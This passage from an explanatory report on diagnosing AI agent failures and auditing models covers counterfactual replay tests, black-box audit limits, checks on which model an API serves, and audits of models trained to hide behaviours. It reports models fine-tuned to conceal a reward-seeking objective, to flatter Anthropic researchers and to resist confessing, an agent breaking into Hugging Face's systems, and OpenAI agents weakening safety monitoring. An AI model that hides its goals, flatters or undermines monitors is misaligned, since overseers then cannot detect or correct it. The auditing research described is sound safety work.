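Some failed runs have no single decisive step. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain. In nine of these cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own decisive mistake. In one run, the browsing agent looked for a page by scrolling, then started again with a calendar. In five cases, two agents shared the blame, as when a coordinator told the browsing agent to click a button that did not exist and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one. In seven, some of which overlap with the others, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the labels that the reviewers considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones, so part of its low score is due to the uncertain labels.

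Ma and colleagues' method, DoVer, tests a diagnosis instead of comparing it with a label. A language model divides the run into attempts and suggests a faulty step in each. It then rewrites the coordinator's plan or its instruction to another agent at that point. The system restores the state from just before the step and continues from the new text three times. On three sets of questions, most of which required web research, the researchers tested 234 suggestions this way:

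| Result | Criterion | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | At least two of the three reruns succeeded | 49 |
| Partly confirmed | In at least two reruns, the agents followed the edit and made clear progress, but fewer than two succeeded | 16 |
| Refuted | In at least two reruns, the agents followed the edit but made little or no progress, and fewer than two succeeded | 46 |
| Inconclusive | Anything else, often because the agents did not follow the edit | 123 |

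In one refuted case, DoVer's hypothesis was that the browsing agent failed because it never found a data file. The agent had already opened the file, and telling it to do so again changed nothing. In an inconclusive case, the new instruction was to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the scaffold gave the agent no tool for that, and rewriting the instruction could not fix this. After the researchers added such a tool and improved how the agent handled PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three previously inconclusive cases.

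A successful rerun does not prove that the edited step caused the failure, since the agents might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this in a simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The original agent continues from the replacement five times, and also continues five times from its own original action:

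repair score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

If four of the five repaired runs succeed and one of the five unrepaired runs does, the score is 60 percentage points. The researchers also remove free text from the replacement so that the diagnosing model can't send the agent a better plan.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with 51.3 points on 62 failures, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model repaired. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step as the decisive one is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. That shortcut did not work here, since forcing a strong model to act at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

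A repair can work at a later step than the one where the error began. Suppose the shop's agent reads an outdated policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Opening the current policy at step 39 could still prevent the wrong refund. After step 40, correcting the text that the agent reads would no longer be enough, because the agent has already paid the refund.

These tests also depend on restoring the earlier state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the random number generator's state, and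 saving it removed the differences. An engineer who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. None of the differences changed the final result, and the test involved no language model, so it is unclear how often such gaps mislead a diagnosis. Canale and Soulis avoid this problem by using an environment without randomness and checking that every replayed observation matches the original.

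### Searching a very long record

Many records of real agent runs are too long for anyone to read in full. After an agent driven by OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

Raj and colleagues built a benchmark for such cases, MegaRCA-Mix, from 50 failed runs whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. The records include settings, system logs, the agent's steps and the grading program's output. Human annotators identified the first consequential error in each run and attributed it to the model, the scaffold, the environment or the grader.

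A judge with tools for opening files tends to settle on a plausible explanation early. Raj and colleagues' method, Continual Search, gives it three further turns, with instructions to challenge its diagnosis and look for evidence it has not read. As a control, they gave the same judge three turns in which they only asked it to reconsider. These are the scores on MegaRCA-Mix and on two benchmarks with short records, each with its own measure (F1 for MegaRCA-Mix):

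| Benchmark | Median record | Judge | First answer | After reconsidering | After searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| AgentRx | 7,200 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
| AgentRx | 7,200 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
| Who&When (short runs) | 2,400 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
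| Who&When (short runs) | 2,400 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

On long records, Opus 4.8's improvement depended on the instruction to search. With the instruction, it had opened 98.5% of the relevant kinds of file by the last turn, compared with 75.6% when it only reconsidered. GPT-5.5 improved just as much without the instruction, so reconsidering may be enough for some judges.

In one run, an agent had to schedule an event and respond if a friend proposed another date. Opus 4.8, the judge, first blamed the agent for stopping too soon, because its three-minute wait for a reply had taken about three real seconds. On the next turn, the judge read a settings file and a log for the first time and found that the full three minutes had passed in simulated time and the environment had delivered nothing. It then blamed the environment instead, which matched the human label.

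When the record of a run is short, a judge has little left to discover after its first answer. Telling it to challenge its diagnosis then mainly pressures it to change the answer, and it may replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. The clearest evidence is GPT-5.5's result on Who&When, where it lost about ten correct diagnoses out of 65. It also lost two on AgentRx, which has only 29 runs.

An incomplete search also distorts the totals. On its first turn, Opus 4.8 found only 5% of the faults in the benchmarks themselves, such as a grader that did not match the instructions. After one more turn it found 50%. It raised no false alarms either time, so even its second count was only half the true number. A purpose-built auditing program found 83% of the faults, but only 51% of the faults it reported were real, so it reported about 1.6 times as many as there were.

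### From a step to a training stage

In the film example, the answer "five" could have come from a bad search, an incomplete table or a counting mistake. Because the record preserves what passed between the parts, it shows the missing film at step 12, which rules out the search and the table. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, lists what logs can contain, including the inputs and results of model and tool calls, messages between agents, timings, stated plans and permissions.

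The survey also warns that even detailed logs may not provide enough evidence. Investigators can't see the reasoning of many commercial models, for instance, and the first mistake may be there. A log also doesn't show how another model would have done in the same scaffold. Finding that out requires a crossed comparison.

Even if the investigator is right to blame the model for skipping *Demon Slayer*, that doesn't show which training stage caused the error. As with the shop's assistant, every stage shaped the weights used at each step of the run. The model may also have skipped it because the decoder drew an unlikely token.

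Once engineers know the decisive step, they can test whether random sampling explains the failure. They can restore the state before step 16 and run that step 100 times. If the model skips the film only three times, the original run was probably unlucky in its sampling. If it skips the film every time, random sampling is not the explanation, and the engineers can check whether any copies of the model saved between training stages also skip it when given the same context.

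## What an outside auditor can learn from queries alone

An outside auditor usually can't restore an agent's earlier state or test the copies of a model that its developer saved during training. With query access, she can only send inputs and read outputs. She can learn a lot this way about what a system does, but she can identify the source of a behaviour only if systems with different histories answer differently.

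### Two systems that answer alike

Suppose two versions of the shop's assistant both steer customers towards the shop's own brand of jacket. Version A follows an instruction in a hidden system prompt. Version B has no such prompt, but the shop fine-tuned its model on conversations in which staff steered customers the same way. Suppose also that, given the same conversation, any reply has the same probability in both versions.

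The auditor then can't tell the versions apart, however many questions she asks and however cleverly she chooses them. The probability of a whole exchange of questions x and replies y is

P(exchange) = ∏ C(xᵢ | exchange so far) × R(yᵢ | exchange so far, xᵢ)

C is the auditor's rule for choosing the next question, and R is the system's probability of giving a particular reply. C is the same for both versions because it depends only on what the auditor has seen, and R is the same by assumption. Each possible exchange is therefore as likely with one version as with the other, and so is any verdict she bases on it.

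She can reduce her mistakes only by sometimes declining to give a verdict. Suppose she answers "prompt" with probability p, "fine-tuning" with probability q and "I can't tell" with probability r. She is wrong about version A with probability q and about version B with probability p. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of these two error rates is at least

(1 − r) / 2

If she declines 20% of the time, she will be wrong about one of the versions at least 40% of the time.

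Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, prove this for an auditor who must approve or block an update to an agent. They describe the proof as a standard argument applied to audits. In one example, a hospital tests a rule that gives on-call doctors a temporary pass for exporting records. In the safe case, every pass expires before the next shift. In the harmful case, a separate program keeps renewing some of them. The audit record doesn't show whether passes expire or are renewed, so it looks the same in both cases.

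The researchers also simulated 272 such pairs, each with a safe and a harmful update that had identical audit records. All nine decision rules they tried gave the same answers for both updates in every pair. The theorem guarantees this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the records contained no accidental clue to which update was harmful.

Evidence from after the update did separate the pairs. With up to 20,000 outcomes to examine, a monitoring program reliably approved the safe updates and blocked the harmful ones, though in a harder set of simulations it reached reliable decisions in only 4 of 18 settings. Monitoring works there because safe and harmful updates eventually have different outcomes. The two versions of the shop's assistant never behave differently, so watching them for longer would not help, and someone would have to delete the prompt and ask again to tell them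 apart.

Real systems will rarely match so exactly. A model with a hidden prompt might recite it on request, or lose track of it in a long conversation. But small differences are of little use to an auditor with few questions. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of replies. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, shows that after m independent questions this difference is at most

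D = 1 − (1 − τ)^m

An auditor who always gives a verdict will be wrong about at least one of the versions at least (1 − D)/2 of the time. If τ is 0.001 and she asks 100 questions, D is at most 9.5%, so she will be wrong about that version at least 45% of the time.

### How many questions it takes to see a rare behaviour

Before looking for the source of a behaviour, the auditor has to observe it. Suppose a fraction ε of inputs triggers it. The probability that m random questions all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To see the behaviour with probability 1 − η, it is therefore enough to ask

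m = ln(1/η) / ε

questions. For a behaviour triggered by one input in a thousand, this gives 2,996 questions for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Srivastava presents these as the numbers an auditor requires, although the proof shows only that they are sufficient. The distinction hardly matters here, since the exact minimum for a 95% chance is 2,995.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws her questions from a mix in which the behaviour has frequency ε. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly on clear roads. A driver in a snowy region meets snow on nearly every trip, so a fault that was rare in the tests may be common for that driver. Knowledge of the system can also help the auditor, because if she suspects that the shop's assistant is wrong about refunds, she can ask only about refunds.

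An auditor also needs many errors to build an error profile. Estimating the share of errors that are of one type, when that share is near one half, takes about 280 errors for a standard error of 3 percentage points. If one question in a thousand produces an error, the auditor would need to ask about 280,000 random questions to find that many.

### Comparing an unknown system with known ones

An auditor can learn more from the same questions if she also has systems whose properties she knows. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, tested this approach on three collections of systems:

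| Property to detect | Systems | Difference between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive fine-tuning data | 100 fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model | Half had learned from questions and answers about politics and government |
| Persuasive system prompt | 100 configurations of the model Mistral Small | Half had a sentence telling them to prefer natural, time-tested approaches |
| Restricted documents | 120 configurations of Ministral 8B with document search | Some could search invented finance or personnel files |

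The researchers sent the same questions to every system and converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They used the distances between the systems' replies to place each system as a point in a space with few dimensions. They then trained a classifier on the systems whose property was known and used it to predict the property of the others.

The choice of questions mattered greatly. On the document task, with 80 labelled systems to learn from, the classifier made almost no mistakes after 10 questions that the researchers' method had picked as informative. Its error rate was still above 10% after about 20 questions that the method had picked as uninformative. Even questions on apparently unrelated subjects produced better-than-chance results in all three tasks. Helm and colleagues suggest, for example, that a question about sport could reveal training on politics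 because politics sometimes concerns sports betting laws.

A few questions can be enough. If a fraction ρ of possible questions reveals nothing about the property, then m random questions are all useless with probability ρ^m. For ρ = 0.7, the chance that ten questions are all useless is only 2.8%. In simulations, however, asking more questions did not make up for having too few labelled systems.

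Each of these tasks varied one source, whether fine-tuning data, the system prompt or the document store, and held the others fixed, so none of them tested whether a classifier can tell one source from another. The classifier learned to detect the persuasive prompt, for example, but didn't have to consider whether fine-tuning could have produced the same advice. An auditor who wanted to distinguish prompts from fine-tuning would need reference systems of both kinds, just as the mixture model needs a measured signature for every source. Even with a perfect collection of reference systems, the classifier could only guess between versions A and B of the shop's assistant.

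Helm and colleagues suggest that an auditor with a labelled collection of models can infer any property with better than chance accuracy. But their theorem assumes that the two groups' replies differ, and an auditor comparing two possible sources of the same behaviour doesn't know whether they do.

An outside auditor may also be unable to build the collection. All 100 fine-tuned models came from one base model that anyone can download, but an auditor usually can't make 100 fine-tuned copies of a company's private model.

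### Checking which model an API serves

Many companies sell access to openly available models through an API. A customer may want to know whether the company is running the advertised model. This question is narrower than where an error began, and it has a clear standard of comparison because the auditor can run her own copy of the model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat it as a two-sample test. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from her own copy and from the API, then calculates

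distance = S(copy, copy) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(copy, API)

S is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If both sets of replies come from the same distribution, the distance should be close to zero. To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the auditor repeats the calculation many times, drawing both sets of replies from her own copy.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a changed model about three times in four. The changes were compressed weights and watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning examples were computer code and the prompts were Wikipedia passages.

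In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each check cost less than a dollar. But a positive result has several possible explanations, including compressed weights, fine-tuning and a faulty decoding setting. Some of the services were further from Meta's weights than a different language model would have been, and the test alone can't distinguish a substitute model from a serious fault in serving.

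Honest providers also run models in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that tries to separate this variation from the use of a cheaper model. For each reply, the auditor's copy calculates

z = Σ (surprise of token − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance of surprise)

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The test then finds the temperature at which the replies' scores balance around zero. A provider's decoding settings or default system prompt shift all the scores together, so this step largely removes their effect. A reply from a substitute model is more likely to remain surprising at any temperature, so the test counts the replies whose z is still above 3.

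On 26 services with no sign of unusual treatment, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When the researchers simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to another model, the test caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, with its threshold raised to allow for legitimate variation, caught none in the settings where the researchers compared the two tests.

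This is the best evidence that an auditor can partly separate decoding from the model's weights without changing anything, though she needs the advertised model's weights to do it. In one setting, where the substitute was an older Qwen model with the same number of parameters, *API-TAIL* detected it 69% of the time when the replies came from one provider and never when they came from the developer's own platform. The way a company serves a model can therefore hide which model it is.

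The number of requests an auditor needs depends on how often a changed model gives itself away. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) extends the formula for rare behaviours to

m = ln(1/δ) / (εs)

ε is the share of requests that go to the changed model, s is the chance that one of its replies looks different, and δ is the accepted chance of missing the change. When a small Qwen model with compressed weights answered 10% of requests, s was 0.42 on a prompt with many plausible replies, so about 72 requests would be enough to detect the change. On a more predictable prompt s was only 0.06, too close to the 5% rate of false alarms to be useful.

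An outside auditor has no copy of a private model to compare a service's replies with. *DiFR* (2025) points out that Gao and colleagues' test needs only samples of text, so she could still compare the service's current replies with ones she collected a month earlier. A difference would show that something had changed, but the cause could be new weights, a different prompt or a serving fault.

### Planted flaws in medical models

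*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) tested how well a language model can find faults in other models through queries. Using data from a large trial of stroke treatments, Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict whether a patient would die, or would die or become dependent on others, within six months. The models used 25 facts about each patient and ranged from simple regressions to neural networks.

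The researchers then made three faulty copies of each model. One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each without knowing which were faulty. It could submit invented patient records, read the predictions and do calculations.

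The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 faulty models, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was present but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the program did not find in the model. Clean models received more reports than faulty ones, averaging 17.3 per audit compared with 10.0, so ranking the models by number of reports would have put them in the wrong order.

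The order in which an audit listed problems was more useful than how many it listed. In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw came first. But 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also listed at least one problem, so being listed first did not prove that a problem was serious.

A program the researchers wrote for the task found all 24 flaws. They wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw to look for, and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra listed the same three, so the study doesn't show how well either would find a kind of flaw that nobody had described in advance. The task was also much easier than auditing a chatbot, which accepts any text as input and may reply differently each time.

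A program added each planted flaw to a model's output before GPT-6 Astra saw it. Bad training data could have produced the same predictions, so even an auditor who described the flaw perfectly would not have known whether to retrain the model or fix the program that altered its output.

When the researchers supplied the weights of two clean neural networks, GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of them barely improved, accounting for 95.1% of the variation in predictions instead of 94.7%. Weights could have helped much more in locating a planted flaw. An auditor could have used them to calculate a prediction directly, compared it with the one the tool returned, and seen that the difference arose outside the model. The researchers did not test this because they never supplied the weights of a faulty model.

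### Looking for behaviours that models hide

Some audits look for behaviours that a model conceals. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with a language model that they had trained to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to keep this objective secret. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data identified the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

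This result favours greater access, but only one team was limited to queries, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show which mattered more. When a language-model agent later played the same game, tools for reading the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were both key to winning. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts on its own and in 42% when it could combine the findings of many parallel investigations.

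In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned 56 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, loyalty to a particular country or opposition to AI regulation. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, submitting up to ten guesses each time.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50% without access to the model's internals. They used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts, and the agent read the replies. Tools that examined the model's internal activity had mixed results overall, though one raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88% in one group of models.

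The low scores of some tools partly reflect how the agent used them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce the right evidence without improving the agent's success. The agent often tried a useful tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation, or could not pick out the relevant finding from the rest. A skilled person might learn more from the same access.

One of the models gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but enthusiastic praise and treated everyone else normally. The agent discovered this by having the model write messages as if it were the user. Some began with statements like "I am a researcher from Anthropic", because the model had learned from conversations with such users. When the agent sent these messages back, the model responded with praise. The agent's queries thus gave it information about the fine-tuning data as well as the behaviour, although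 a hidden system prompt that mentioned Anthropic might have had a similar effect.

All 56 models acquired their behaviour through fine-tuning, so the agent never had to work out which source was responsible. An auditor can find a behaviour with one convincing example of it, but finding its source also requires evidence that the other possible sources would not have produced the behaviour.

Some of the models learned each behaviour from example conversations and others from documents, so they provide a small test of whether queries can reveal a model's history. Direct questions produced an admission about 9% of the time in the first group and about 51% in the second. An auditor who knew these rates could tell the two histories apart by asking about 10 questions, with a 5% chance of error either way.

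The researchers then trained the models not to confess. After the stronger of two methods, the rates were about 1% and 2%, and the same auditor would need roughly 1,500 questions. This later training had removed most of this trace of the models' history. Models that had learned from documents were still easier to audit, which shows that other traces survived.

### What each kind of access adds

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that query access alone prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately. For example, an auditor who sees a refusal can't examine the model apart from any filter on its inputs or outputs. The paper recommends access to weights, as well as to documents, code and training data, which help auditors trace problems to their sources.

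*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that auditors should have at least query access. The paper notes that the same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor who saw only the data could not be sure how the finished system behaves. With queries, auditors test the system that people actually use. Query access also protects trade secrets and lets auditors use the same test on systems that work in different ways.

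These arguments are compatible, because Cen and Alur mainly want to establish what a system does. They accept that queries are not always sufficient, and their example from Facebook shows why. Around 2017, the formula that ranked posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider could have noticed too many angry posts, but the weighting was in the company's records.

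*AuditBench* does not refute Casper and colleagues either, even though its best tools used only the model's outputs. It measured whether an agent could find a behaviour, whereas much of their argument is about explaining and repairing one. For diagnosis, the useful question is which sources each kind of access can separate:

| Access | What the auditor can do | Sources it helps separate |
|---|---|---|
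| Outputs | Repeat and vary questions; compare the replies with those of known systems | Random sampling from errors that recur every time |
| Token probabilities | See whether the wrong token was likely or an unlucky draw | Decoding from whatever shaped the probabilities |
| The model without its scaffold | Ask again without the hidden prompt, tools or fetched pages | Scaffold from the rest of the system |
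| Weights | Run the model on other hardware and software | Serving from training |
| Base model | Check whether the error existed before later training | Pretraining from fine-tuning and the reward model |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Find the stage at which the error appeared or grew | Fine-tuning from the reward model |
| Training data and reward scores | Search for examples or rewards that favour the error | Particular examples or rewards within a stage |

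The test in the third row would settle the jacket example in minutes. Without the hidden prompt, version A stops favouring the shop's brand, while version B still favours it. The tests in the last three rows give less certain answers, which someone would have to confirm by retraining the model with different data or rewards.

Some methods need only part of this access. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares the token scores of a fine-tuned model with those of a reference model and amplifies the differences, which exposes words that the fine-tuned model would almost never print. On the AuditBench models, the method also worked without the base model, because the researchers could use a version with a safety prompt as the reference. They call the method black-box, but an auditor who received only text could not use it, and Casper and colleagues would classify access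 to token probabilities as grey-box.

Outside audits of the largest American developers may soon become routine. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

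It is unclear what access these auditors will have. If they can only send queries, they may find dangerous behaviour but will seldom be able to check a company's explanation of it. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had, so the companies should at least publish that. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a separate concern about who will audit the auditors, though Desai's own company sells such assessments.

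Even complete access does not guarantee a diagnosis. In October 2026, ABC News reported on two cases in which OpenAI's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI had the weights, the training records and the logs. It suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. When the company traced the goblins, it could search thousands of outputs for a distinctive word and compare their rewards. Two incidents provide much less to compare, and an engineer would have to reproduce the behaviour before testing an explanation.
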